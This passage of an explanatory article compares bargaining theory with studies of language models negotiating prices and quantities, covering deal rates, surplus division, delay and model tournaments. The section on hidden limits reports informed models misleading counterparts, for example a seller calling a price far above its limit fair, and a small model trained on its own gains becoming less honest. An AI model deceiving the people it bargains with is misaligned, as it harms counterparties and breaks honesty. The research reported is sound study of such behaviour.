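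Efficient trade may also be possible if the two limits are correlated. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) drop a different assumption, that the amount a person would pay or accept for the item doesn't depend on how much money they have. They find that efficient trade is possible if private information doesn't affect people's preferences too strongly. This result is relevant to human buyers making large purchases, but much less so to a model scored only on the money it gains.

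The share of the surplus that traders lose shrinks quickly as their number grows, so the loss is most severe in two-party bargaining. Ausubel and colleagues cite a result for markets with m buyers and m sellers, in which this share falls roughly in proportion to 1/m².

### Both sides name one price

The theorem rules out perfection but leaves open how close to it rational bargainers can get. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studies the one-round version of the game that Miceli-Barone and colleagues use. The buyer and seller each submit one sealed price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's.

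Suppose each reservation price is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and both sides know this. As before, b is the buyer's limit and s is the seller's. The game has an equilibrium in which both sides follow straight-line rules:

seller's price = 2s/3 + 1/4

buyer's price = 2b/3 + 1/12

The buyer's rule comes from weighing two effects of a slightly higher bid. The seller's asking prices start at 1/4, so a bid of x already wins a deal at any asking price from 1/4 to x. Raising the bid adds half the increase to the price of each of those deals, which costs the buyer an amount proportional to (x − 1/4)/2. It also wins extra deals at a price of about x, each worth b − x to the buyer. The best bid sets b − x equal to (x − 1/4)/2, which gives x = 2b/3 + 1/12. The seller's rule follows in the same way.

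If the unit is $1,000, a seller with a limit of $400 asks for about $517. A buyer with a limit of $700 bids $550, and they trade at about $533. A buyer with a limit of $600 bids only about $483, so there is no trade and the $200 surplus is lost. In general, the two sides trade only if the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter of the unit, which is $250 here.

Among feasible scenarios, the fraction with a surplus of at least t is (1 − t)². With t = 1/4 this gives a deal rate of 9/16, or 56.3 percent. But the lost deals are the small ones. The average surplus is 1/2 in completed deals and only 1/3 across all feasible scenarios, so joint efficiency is

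9/16 × (1/2) / (1/3) = 27/32 = 84.4%

No other rules would do better in this case. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that when both limits are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, completed deals must have an average surplus of at least 1/2 in any equilibrium of any bargaining game. Giving up the deals with the smallest surpluses first meets that constraint with the fewest lost deals, and the average reaches 1/2 once all deals with a surplus below 1/4 are gone. The highest possible deal rate is therefore 9/16, and the highest possible joint efficiency is 27/32.

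By symmetry, the buyer and seller each average a 50 percent surplus share, but the split varies from deal to deal. For example, a seller with a limit of 0 and a buyer with a limit of 0.5 trade at 1/3, which gives the seller two-thirds of the surplus. Each side's captured surplus is 28.1 percent, and its money-weighted capture is 42.2 percent. Two perfectly rational players would therefore each score about 28 percent on captured surplus in this setting, a score that would make a language model look weak in most rankings.

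Ausubel and colleagues raise an objection to this equilibrium. In 7/16 of feasible scenarios, both sides learn from the two prices that a surplus exists but is smaller than 1/4, and they still have to walk away. Real negotiators would be tempted to try again, but the theorem still holds with a second round because bargainers who expect one will hold back more in the first. If both sides discount later deals at the same rate, more than 9/16 of feasible scenarios may eventually end in a deal, but joint efficiency after discounting still can't exceed 27/32. Without discounting, the limit of 9/16 applies to the deal rate itself.

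These numbers are specific to limits drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. For other distributions, *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that bargainers with private information can still realise at least half of the available gains, provided the seller's median limit is below the buyer's. This guarantee covers surplus, and the deal rate could be lower. In the uniform case, if the price is fixed at 0.5 with no bargaining, the two sides trade in half of the feasible scenarios and realise 75 percent of the surplus.

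Language models can exceed such limits. Gemini 1.0 Ultra's deal rate was about 92 percent, well above an upper bound of about 74 percent that Deng and colleagues quote from related theoretical models, which make different assumptions about what the two sides know. The theoretical limits apply when both sides exploit every advantage. Two models that concede readily can close more deals than that, so the higher deal rate does not mean that Gemini bargained better than a perfectly rational player. A tougher counterpart could take advantage of their readiness to concede.

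### The seller makes one final offer

The division also depends on who controls the offers. Suppose the seller names one price, the buyer accepts or refuses, and the negotiation ends there. The limits are again uniform from 0 to 1. At a price of p, the buyer accepts with probability 1 − p and the seller gains p − s. The seller's average gain is (1 − p) × (p − s), which is largest halfway between its own limit and 1:

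best final offer = (1 + s) / 2

If buyers' limits range up to $1,000, a seller with a limit of $400 therefore asks for $700. A deal is feasible with any buyer whose limit is between $400 and $1,000, but only the half with limits above $700 accept. This fraction is the same for any seller's limit, so the deal rate is 50 percent.

In completed deals, this seller always gains $300. A buyer with a limit of $700 leaves the seller the whole surplus, while one with a limit of $1,000 keeps half of it. To find the average, let u be the surplus as a fraction of the largest possible surplus, 1 − s. In completed deals u is equally likely to be anywhere from 1/2 to 1, and the seller's share is 1/(2u), so

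seller's mean surplus share = 2 × ∫ 1/(2u) du, from u = 1/2 to u = 1, = ln 2 = 69.3%

Multiplying by the deal rate gives a captured surplus of 34.7 percent. For the money-weighted figure, the seller gains (1 − s)/2 in half of the feasible scenarios, which averages (1 − s)/4 across all of them. The average surplus across all feasible scenarios is (1 − s)/2, so the seller's money-weighted capture is 50 percent. The buyer gets 25 percent, and the remaining 25 percent is lost.

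All of this depends on the offer being final. If the seller can come back with another price, a refusal suggests that the buyer's limit is low, which gives the seller a reason to ask for less. A buyer who expects this may refuse a price within its limit. In a test with ten rounds, a model that calls an offer final can still make another while rounds remain.

### Same money, different scores

This seller earns exactly as much as one that always trades at the midpoint between the two limits. That makes the two useful to compare, even though the theorem rules out always trading at the midpoint as an equilibrium when limits are private.

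| | Deal rate | Seller's surplus share | Seller's captured surplus | Seller's money-weighted capture | Joint efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side names one price | 56.3% | 50% | 28.1% | 42.2% | 84.4% |
| Fixed price of 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Seller's final offer | 50% | 69.3% | 34.7% | 50% | 75% |
| Always the midpoint | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The last two sellers have the same money-weighted capture, but their captured surplus differs by more than 15 points. For example, suppose a seller with a limit of $0 meets one buyer with a limit of $200 and another with a limit of $800. If it makes a final offer of $500, the first buyer refuses and it gains $500 from the second. If it sells at the midpoint instead, it gains $100 and $400, also $500 in total. The final-offer seller's shares of the surplus are 0 and 62.5 percent, which average 31.3 percent, while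 the midpoint seller averages 50 percent.

A seller who makes a final offer gives up deals in narrow zones to get more from wide ones, so an average that weights both equally understates how much the seller earns. For any given seller's limit, the final offer fails in half of the feasible scenarios, but those scenarios contain only a quarter of the available money. In the other half, the seller gets two-thirds of the remaining three-quarters, which is 50 percent of all the money available.

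The choice of measure can also change which strategy is best. A seller that wanted to maximize captured surplus rather than money would ask for less. If its price is a fraction k of the way from its own limit to 1, its captured surplus is −k × ln k, which is largest when k is about 0.368 instead of 0.5. It would then close 63.2 percent of feasible deals, and its captured surplus, which is its score in the ranking, would rise from 34.7 to 36.8 percent. Its money-weighted capture would fall from 50 to 46.5 percent, which means it would earn 7 percent less.

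## Simulations compared with game-theoretic predictions

Three studies have two language models bargain and compare the results with what economists predict for rational players. Deng and colleagues tested Gemini 1.0 Ultra in July 2024, and their results are now mainly of historical interest. The other two studies date from 2026 and cover newer models. In all three, the models closed more than 90 percent of the deals they should have, and differed from the theory mostly in how long they took and how they divided the surplus.

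### What the 74 percent bound measures

Deng and colleagues gave each side one of ten reservation prices, from $1,000 to $1,900 in steps of $100, and ran ten conversations for each combination. On average, prices were above the midpoint by 8.7 percent of the surplus. The deal rate was about 92 percent, higher than the theoretical upper bound of about 74 percent that they quote.

Blumrosen and Mizrahi (2016), in *Approximating Gains-from-Trade in Bilateral Trading*, prove that no bargaining procedure can guarantee rational players more than 2/e, or about 74 percent, of the optimal expected gain from trade. This bound applies to joint efficiency, where Gemini reached 92.7 percent, and not to the deal rate. It is also a worst case over all possible distributions of reservation prices. Rational players can do much better with other distributions, for example 84.4 percent when both reservation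 prices are uniform from 0 to 1. The 74 percent figure is also out of date as a worst case, because Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, proved that the exact figure is one half.

A fairer comparison would use the reservation prices that Gemini actually had, which is possible with a formula in *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets* (Liu, Qin and Wang, 2026). Suppose rational players know that all ten reservation prices are equally likely for each side. To discourage players from misstating their reservation prices, the rules must leave extra money to buyers with higher ones and sellers with lower ones. After these payments, a trade with a surplus of d adds 2d − $900 to a common budget, which must not end up negative. Trades with a surplus of $500 or more add to the budget, and smaller ones reduce it.

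The best procedure therefore gives up the trades with the smallest surplus first. Allowing all 28 combinations with a surplus of at least $300 leaves $2,800 in the budget. Each of the eight combinations with a surplus of $200 costs $500, so the remaining budget covers 70 percent of those trades. The nine combinations with a surplus of $100 never trade. The total gain is $15,120 out of $16,500, a joint efficiency of 91.6 percent, and the deal rate is 74.7 percent.

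Gemini's joint efficiency was about one point above this maximum, a difference that could be chance, but its deal rate was 17 points higher. Deng and colleagues were right that Gemini closed more deals than rational players could, but the 74 percent bound was the wrong evidence for this, and its closeness to 74.7 is a coincidence. Every feasible combination had a deal rate of at least 70 percent, including those with only $100 to share. Rational players would have lost those deals by holding out for a better price.

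### Inferring patience from prices

In a second experiment, Deng and colleagues told each Gemini model both limits, so that Rubinstein's formula applies. The instructions told the models either to be patient or that they were busy and should close quickly, even at a slightly worse price, but gave no discount factors. The seller's limit was $1,000 and the buyer's ranged up to $2,900. When the buyer's limit was $2,000 or more, busy sellers kept about 78 percent of the surplus and patient ones about 63 percent. With equal discount factors d, the formula gives the first proposer a share of 1/(1 + d), which implies a d of 0.28 for the busy models and 0.59 for the patient ones.

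The direction agrees with the theory, but these numbers are implausible as a measure of how Gemini valued time. In one transcript from the first experiment, two models with the same instruction to be patient exchanged ten messages before agreeing on how to split $100. If each message after the first counts as a round, a factor of 0.59 implies that the deal had lost more than 99 percent of its value by the time they agreed. A high opening demand could also help the seller without any impatience, and the formula doesn't separate that effect from the effect of impatience.

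### Bargaining over quantity and payment

Liang and Xu used a more complicated game. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. The buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds.

With low demand, the best quantity is 40 units. Because demand varies, the buyer expects revenue of $2,160.63 from those units instead of the full $2,400. The seller's cost is $1,200, so the expected surplus is $960.63. Every scenario in this game is feasible.

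The study, from July 2026, covers 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Its main figures come from the 2,160 negotiations where a model faced a copy of itself. These ended in agreement 98.9 percent of the time and realised 95.4 percent of the first-best surplus, before accounting for delay. Wrong quantities account for 2.9 of the missing 4.6 percentage points, failed negotiations for 1.1 and loss-making contracts for 0.6.

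The models took an average of 2.98 rounds to reach agreement, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. Rational players settle immediately if the buyer makes the first offer. If the seller does, a buyer with high demand accepts, and one with low demand makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in round two. The strongest models from each company averaged 3.25 rounds, compared with 2.75 for the weakest, but realised more of the surplus, 98.9 percent compared with 91.0.

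### The cost of delay

Liang and Xu account for delay by multiplying each side's gain by its discount factor once for every round after the first. Suppose the first-best surplus is $1,000 and the two sides split it evenly in round three. If both discount factors are 0.9, each gain of $500 is worth 0.9² × $500 = $405. The total is $810, so discounted efficiency is 81 percent. If the buyer's factor is 0.4 instead, the buyer's gain is worth 0.4² × $500 = $80, and discounted efficiency falls to 48.5 percent. Undiscounted efficiency is 100 percent in both cases.

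When the discount factors differ, discounted efficiency depends on the price, unlike ordinary joint efficiency. If the impatient buyer had kept only $200 of the $1,000, the discounted total would have been $32 + $648 = $680. Deals that favour the patient side therefore score higher.

Averaged over four patience settings, the models' discounted efficiency was 66.2 percent, compared with 96.4 percent in equilibrium. The loss from delay was about 21 percent of the first-best surplus when both discount factors were 0.9, and about 34 percent when the buyer's was 0.4 and the seller's 0.9. Discounting can also change how models rank. Qwen3-Max and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had an undiscounted efficiency of 98.7 percent, but Qwen3-Max took 3.75 rounds on average and had a discounted efficiency of 50.8 percent, while Gemini took 2.45 rounds and had 79.3 percent.

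Liang and Xu caution that discounted efficiency does not estimate real losses. A round between two programs takes seconds, and costly delays come from sources such as human review and approval. Because the researchers chose the discount factor in the instructions themselves, they describe discounted efficiency as a stress test for cases where delay is expensive. For a company that loses nothing when its model takes three rounds instead of one, the relevant figure is the undiscounted efficiency of 95.4 percent. When they removed discounting from the instructions, negotiations lengthened from 3.39 to 4.02 rounds, with no detectable change in undiscounted efficiency.

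### Who gets the surplus

The buyer's surplus share in self-play varied widely between companies:

| Company | Strongest model | Middle model | Weakest model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2: 37.9% | GPT-5-mini: 41.9% | GPT-4o-mini: 39.8% | 39.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 53.9% | Gemini 3 Flash: 51.4% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 44.3% | 49.9% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max: 91.4% | Qwen3-32B: 66.8% | Qwen2.5-14B: 52.7% | 70.3% |

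When Qwen3-Max negotiated with a copy of itself, the seller kept only 8.6 percent of the surplus, which could equally mean that the model is an excellent buyer or a terrible seller. To separate these explanations, Liang and Xu had the three strongest models negotiate with each other 1,440 times, and every negotiation ended in a deal. Qwen3-Max kept about 60 percent of the surplus as a buyer but 27.3 percent as a seller. Gemini 3 Pro, which had split the surplus almost evenly with itself, did best in both roles, keeping 66.7 percent as a buyer and 47.9 percent as a seller. GPT-5.2 kept 54.7 percent as a buyer and 43.3 percent as a seller.

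The wording of the instructions may also have influenced the split, because the buyer was told that its knowledge of demand was a "private advantage" and the seller was told that it had an "information disadvantage". Liang and Xu therefore describe the shares as behaviour under one set of instructions, not as a fixed bias of each model.

The instructions also gave both models both discount factors. The side with the higher factor should get more, and it did, but by much less than the equilibrium predicts:

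| Buyer's discount factor | Seller's discount factor | Buyer's share in equilibrium | Buyer's share observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51.3% | 51.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 25.0% | 51.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13.1% | 40.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91.4% | 70.9% |

Lowering the buyer's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.7 should have halved its share, but the share hardly changed. The match in the first row is also weak evidence that the models reason like rational players, since a model that always aimed for an even split would match the prediction too.

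Liang and Xu call patience the strongest influence on the split and attribute 90 percent of the explained variation in the buyer's share to it. However, their four factors together explain only about 15 percent of the variation between negotiations, so patience accounts for about 14 percent of the total variation. The analysis also doesn't include which company made the model.

A company that delegates its bargaining can put a discount factor other than its true one in the instructions. Liang and Xu tested this for a true factor of 0.9, with a counterpart whose instructions also stated 0.9. As sellers, all nine models did best on average when the instructions stated the true factor. As buyers, five did better when the instructions made them less patient. With a stated factor of 0.7, GPT-5-mini gained an extra $234 per negotiation and GPT-4o-mini an extra $278. In theory, appearing less patient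 should hurt a bargainer. These buyers probably gained because a factor of 0.7 barely reduced the buyer's share but shortened negotiations from 3.39 to 3.09 rounds.

I would expect smaller gains in practice.

The researchers picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, with only 15 negotiations per setting in each condition. Selecting from such small samples tends to overstate the benefit. Each side in the game is also told the other's discount factor, whereas a real counterpart would not see the instructions.

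### Contracts that lose money

Among the weakest models, one from each company, 19.2 percent of completed agreements gave one side a negative expected profit, although the instructions forbade accepting such a contract. The rate was 0.6 percent for the middle models and zero for the strongest. Nearly all such contracts involved the two models that do not reason before answering, GPT-4o-mini (36.2 percent) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0 percent). Gemini 2.5 Flash, which does reason, had a rate of 2.9 percent. The two models without reasoning are also the oldest, so the results don't show whether their age or the lack of reasoning is responsible.

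Most of these contracts look like arithmetic errors. In the laptop example, the instructions state the reservation price, but here the buyer has to calculate it from uncertain demand. In 109 of the 138 cases, the buyer paid more than its expected revenue. One buyer with low demand offered $2,400 for 40 units and said this allowed a small profit, but it meant an expected loss of $239.37. Sellers made the other 29 errors, although they only have to multiply the quantity by $30 to find their costs. One seller proposed 45 units for $900 and told the buyer that this covered its costs, which were $1,350.

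Like other limit violations, these contracts hardly affect joint efficiency, so a company that measured only joint efficiency and the agreement rate could miss them. Checking the profit with ordinary software before signing would catch them, and Liang and Xu recommend this for weaker models.

### Hidden limits and misleading messages

Despite its title, *Used Car Salesbots?* is about groceries such as rice, salt and canned tuna. Miceli-Barone and colleagues varied which side knew the other's reservation price. A side that didn't know it received only the range it came from. Five models each played against a copy of themselves, with 80 negotiations per condition. Deal rates stayed near 100 percent throughout, but the buyer's captured surplus changed considerably:

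| Model | Both know both limits | Only the seller knows both | Only the buyer knows both | Each knows only its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.9% | 70.1% | 31.8% | 52.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.4% | 69.4% | 35.1% | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.3% | 66.1% | 36.9% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1% | 59.2% | 33.4% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.1% | 58.3% | 34.5% | 40.4% |

Theory predicts that the better-informed side gets most of the surplus. In all five models, the less-informed side did.

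The offers may explain this result. If they are converted to prices for a kilogram of rice, with limits of $1.65 for the seller and $2.55 for the buyer, the average buyer who knows both limits opens at about $1.76. A buyer who knows only the range opens at about $1.39, which is below the seller's limit, and then rises only to about $1.97. The informed seller comes down to about $1.94, lower than it would go against an informed buyer. They trade at about $1.96, and the buyer keeps roughly two-thirds of the surplus. The uninformed buyer benefits from an extreme opening offer that it might not have made if it had known the seller's limit.

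This strategy carries little risk here, because both sides know that a profitable deal exists and an extreme first offer uses up only one round. Miceli-Barone and colleagues acknowledge that the result may depend on this design. In Deng and colleagues' test, ignorance had the opposite effect. When both Gemini models were busy and knew both limits, the seller kept about 78 percent of the surplus, compared with about 50 percent when only the buyer knew both. The uninformed seller did not know the bargaining range or whether a deal was possible, which may explain why the two studies' results differ, although their models and rules also differed.

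The informed models also tried to mislead their counterparts. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller with a limit of $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. GPT-5.2 rated the honesty of every informed model from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against its own interest). The averages ranged from 1.0 to 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. On a similar scale for credulity, the uninformed models averaged between 2.3 and 2.7, where 2 means evaluating claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them. Despite this, the informed models got less of the surplus.

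That doesn't show dishonesty is useless, because the informed side might have done even worse without it. Comparing the five models doesn't help either. They differ somewhat in honesty and hardly at all in average captured surplus, but in self-play that average is always half the deal rate, however honest the model is.

Removing the messages is a better test of whether they matter. With GPT-5.2, this reduced the uninformed buyer's surplus share from about 68 to 60 percent. The uninformed seller's share fell from about 57 to 56 percent, which is within the margin of error. Messages seem to have helped the uninformed buyer, but the numerical offers explain most of the effect.

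The honesty scores are approximate. One of the researchers rated 20 negotiations by hand and gave the same score as GPT-5.2 only 27 percent of the time. A second model, GLM 5.2, ranked the experiments by honesty in almost the same order as GPT-5.2, so comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the scores themselves. The two models agreed less about credulity.

Honesty changed much more when Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own captured surplus. In the most extreme case, a trained seller faced an untrained buyer who didn't know its limit. The seller's honesty score fell by 0.72 points, the deal rate fell by 28 percentage points, and the price rose by 47 percent of the surplus, to slightly above the buyer's own limit on average. When the researchers removed the messages, this seller still got high prices through its offers, but its deal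 rate dropped from 76 to 30 percent, so its messages had mainly helped to get the buyer to accept.

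## Tournaments between models

In a round-robin tournament, every model buys from and sells to every other model. This makes it easier to tell good buying from poor selling than it is in self-play. Bergemann and colleagues, most of them at Yale University, published the results of such a tournament for price bargaining in April 2026.

The five models were DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3. Each played both roles against all five, including itself, which makes 25 pairings. Every pairing negotiated over the same 400 feasible and 200 infeasible scenarios, so none could score well just by getting easier ones. This made 15,000 negotiations in all. All five models are well behind the strongest models of December 2026, so the results are now more useful for showing how deal rate and surplus share behave than for choosing a model.

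### Why sellers had an advantage

The items come from Amazon price records and Craigslist listings. Each Amazon item has a highest and a lowest past price. Craigslist items have only a posted price, so the researchers used that as the high and half of it as the low. They drew the seller's limit at random from between 60 and 90 percent of the low, and the buyer's from between 40 percent of the low and a little above the high. For a Dyson hair dryer with past prices from $365 to $430, the seller's limit could be anywhere from about $219 to $329, and the buyer's from about $146 to $436.

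A seller could therefore always accept less than the lowest past price, which both models could look up. This probably helped sellers, because a sale at that price may look like a good result for the buyer even when the seller gets most of the surplus. For example, if the hair dryer's seller has a limit of $274 and the buyer a limit of $430, a sale at the lowest past price gives the seller 59 percent of the surplus.

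The seller also posted the first price in every negotiation. Bergemann and colleagues treat this as the reason sellers kept most of the surplus. In self-play, the seller's share ranged from 51.5 percent for DeepSeek-V3 to 70.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the results can't separate the effect of going first from the effect of the past prices. A second run with the buyer opening would have helped separate them.

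### Scores by model and role

| Model | Role | Deal rate | Surplus share | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Buyer | 98.0% | 47.2% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Buyer | 96.7% | 44.9% | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Buyer | 94.4% | 35.1% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | Buyer | 94.0% | 34.1% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Buyer | 86.4% | 24.3% | 21.0% |
| o3 | Seller | 95.6% | 77.0% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Seller | 91.7% | 72.6% | 66.6% |
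| GPT-4.1 | Seller | 95.2% | 57.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Seller | 94.9% | 57.6% | 54.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Seller | 92.1% | 49.6% | 45.7% |

o3 led on both measures in both roles, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was last on both as a buyer. As a seller, though, Flash was about as good as GPT-4.1, while DeepSeek-V3 went from third place among buyers to last among sellers. Averaging the two roles would put DeepSeek-V3 (39.4 percent) and Flash (37.9 percent) almost level and hide the fact that one is the better buyer and the other the better seller.

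o3's opening price as a seller was the most distinctive behaviour, averaging 3.04 times its limit, while the other sellers asked for about twice theirs. With the laptop seller's limit of $900, o3 would open at about $2,740 and the others at $1,770 to $1,930. o3 then came down faster than any other seller, giving up 55 percent of its remaining margin per round. As a buyer, it conceded the slowest, at 47 percent per round. Flash conceded the fastest as a buyer, at 67 percent, and its negotiations were the shortest, at 5.7 rounds.

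Bergemann and colleagues interpret o3's approach as price discrimination. A very high opening price lets the seller come down by different amounts for different buyers, so each one pays closer to its own maximum. That is plausible, but the five models differ in many other ways, and the instructions advised all of them to open aggressively. The concession rates also come only from completed deals, so they don't explain why Flash, the buyer that conceded fastest, also failed to reach a deal most often. Its failed negotiations may have gone quite differently.

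### Is there a trade-off between the two measures?

Bergemann and colleagues report that o3 had both the highest surplus share and the highest deal rate, which they argue contradicts the expectation that a negotiator that demands more will close fewer deals. Among the buyers, the models rank in the same order by deal rate as by surplus share. This match is partly luck, because DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 are only 0.4 points apart on deal rate, and each figure has a margin of error of about one point. Among the sellers, the two measures are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.17. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second-highest share but the lowest deal rate.

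Some models have both higher deal rates and higher surplus shares than others, but each model could still face a trade-off between the two. To find out whether o3 does, the researchers would have to make it bargain harder or softer and measure its deal rate. As a seller, o3 could have raised its share from 77 to 85 percent and still come out ahead if it closed at least 86.6 percent of its deals, but the tournament can't show whether it would have. When Bergemann and colleagues trained smaller models on examples of bargaining, the models' shares rose and their deal rates usually fell, which looks much more like a trade-off.

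Studies with more models can better test whether stronger models generally do well on both deal rate and surplus share. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models in three negotiation games: dividing items, agreeing on a treaty and setting a shared budget. More capable models increased the total gain and took more of it when facing weaker counterparts. Giving a model more computation to reason with did not reliably improve its results. Because the study compares different models, it doesn't establish what happens when one model becomes more demanding.

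### Each score belongs to a pairing

The averages hide large differences between counterparts. In the following table, each cell gives the buyer's surplus share and then the pair's deal rate, both in percent:

| Buyer | o3 selling | Gemini 2.5 Pro selling | GPT-4.1 selling | Gemini 2.5 Flash selling | DeepSeek-V3 selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 32.3 / 99.3 | 33.4 / 99.0 | 55.5 / 98.3 | 53.0 / 97.5 | 61.8 / 96.0 |
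| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.8 / 98.8 | 36.6 / 96.5 | 49.9 / 98.5 | 50.6 / 95.8 | 58.3 / 93.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.6 / 96.8 | 23.4 / 92.3 | 38.9 / 95.0 | 41.2 / 95.5 | 47.1 / 90.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22.5 / 91.5 | 26.5 / 87.5 | 40.4 / 98.8 | 37.3 / 97.0 | 48.5 / 97.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6 / 91.5 | 16.8 / 83.0 | 26.8 / 85.3 | 29.8 / 89.0 | 36.5 / 83.3 |

In the deals it closed, Flash kept 11.6 percent of the surplus when it bought from o3 and 36.5 percent when it bought from DeepSeek-V3. Its deal rate was 91.5 percent against o3 and 83.3 percent against DeepSeek-V3. Multiplying share by deal rate gives a captured surplus of 10.6 percent against o3 and 30.4 percent against DeepSeek-V3, nearly three times as much with the same instructions. A researcher who tested Flash only against DeepSeek-V3 and o3 only against itself would find them almost equal, at 30.4 and 32.1 percent.

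The choice of seller affected the buyer's share more than the choice of buyer did. Replacing Flash with o3 as the buyer raised the buyer's average share by 22.9 points, while replacing o3 with DeepSeek-V3 as the seller raised it by 27.4 points. In the newer models Liang and Xu tested, swapping which company's model sold and which bought changed the division of the surplus by 7 to 18 points.

Four of the five buyers closed the most deals with o3, the seller that left them the smallest share. Three of them closed the fewest with DeepSeek-V3, which left them the largest share. So while the better buyers did well on both measures, an individual buyer often got a larger share from the sellers it closed fewer deals with. The sellers' behavior could explain this. o3 opened very high but then made large concessions, which may have kept buyers in the negotiation.

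The product column in the first table multiplies two averages, so it differs slightly from the average of the 25 pairings' own products. For o3 as buyer, the figures are 46.3 and 46.1 percent. The difference is the covariance of the two measures across counterparts:

average of products = product of averages + covariance of deal rate and surplus share

For o3 the covariance is about −0.1 points. It is negative because o3's deal rate was slightly lower against counterparts where its share was higher. The size of a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and o3's deal rates vary by only about 1.2 points around their average, so even a large variation in its shares has little effect. The error can be large only when deal rate and share both vary widely between counterparts, as in the earlier example, where it reached 7.5 points.

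Small errors still matter when two scores are close. In the published table, GPT-4.1 ranks ahead of Flash as a seller, 54.9 percent to 54.7. Calculating the products separately for each pairing gives both models 54.5 percent.

### Cheap and expensive items

Bergemann and colleagues also divided the feasible scenarios into fifths by the model's own reservation price. As buyers, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took between about 42 and 50 percent of the surplus in every fifth, while Flash's share rose from 16.7 percent in the lowest fifth to 29.5 percent in the highest. Its share when buying from DeepSeek-V3 rose from 19.0 to 48.8 percent. DeepSeek-V3's share as a seller fell from 54.9 to 44.9 percent.

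The researchers conclude that strong models scale their offers to the item's value, while weak ones need a wide ZOPA to do well. However, sorting by the buyer's limit groups cheap items with expensive ones for which the buyer's limit is unusually low and the ZOPA is therefore narrow relative to the price. Sorting by the item's past price instead would show whether price itself matters.

Deal rates showed less of a pattern. o3's rate as a buyer stayed between 97 and 99 percent. Flash had its lowest rate, 79.8 percent, in the second fifth and its highest, 89.5 percent, in the top fifth. Within one pairing, each fifth contains only 80 scenarios, so a single negotiation changes the deal rate by 1.25 points.

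These differences affect the choice between captured surplus and money-weighted capture. Scenarios with expensive items usually have more dollars at stake, so Flash as a buyer would probably score better on money-weighted capture. The order of the middle buyers could also change. DeepSeek-V3 finished ahead of GPT-4.1 on the product of the two measures, but GPT-4.1 kept a higher share in the top two fifths, by 5.0 and 0.6 points.

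### Losing sales with o3 as the buyer

In the infeasible scenarios, buyers almost never accepted a loss. Sellers did so more often, and nearly always when o3 was the buyer:

| Seller facing o3 | Infeasible scenarios in which the seller accepted a loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% |
| o3 | 0.0% |

Across the 5,000 infeasible negotiations, sellers accepted 55 losing deals, 50 of them with o3 as the buyer. The published averages imply that GPT-4.1, Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none from the other four buyers, so without o3 as a buyer, all three would have had perfect records as sellers in infeasible scenarios. With o3 included, GPT-4.1 had the worst record of any seller in these scenarios.

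Bergemann and colleagues believe that o3's pressure pushed weaker sellers into these deals, but the behaviour they measured doesn't fully explain them. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Pro made slightly more aggressive first counteroffers than o3 and conceded only a little faster, but no seller sold to it at a loss. Reading the 50 transcripts would show whether o3 used misleading messages, repeated low offers or something else.

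o3 itself almost never accepted a loss, so most of these deals were profitable for the person it represents. Captured surplus and the feasible deal rate neither reward o3 for this extra profit nor count the sellers' larger losses.

A deal rate pooled across feasible and infeasible scenarios would count the losing sales as successes. When o3 bought from GPT-4.1, the pair made 393 deals in the 400 feasible scenarios and at least 23 in the 200 infeasible ones, a pooled rate of at least 69.3 percent. When o3 bought from another copy of itself, the pair made 397 feasible deals and no infeasible ones, a pooled rate of 66.2 percent. The first pair would rank above the second, and also above a pair that made every feasible deal and no infeasible ones, which would score 66.7 percent.

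### Which counterparts to average over

Since the score depends on the counterpart, a ranking also depends on which counterparts it includes and how much each one counts. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, 2026) found the same dependence when they tested ten openly available models in five games other than bargaining. They warn against comparing scores from different pools of opponents. They also found that beyond about 150 runs per pairing, more runs revealed no further differences between models. The Yale tournament has 400 feasible scenarios per pairing, although bargaining may need more runs than those games.

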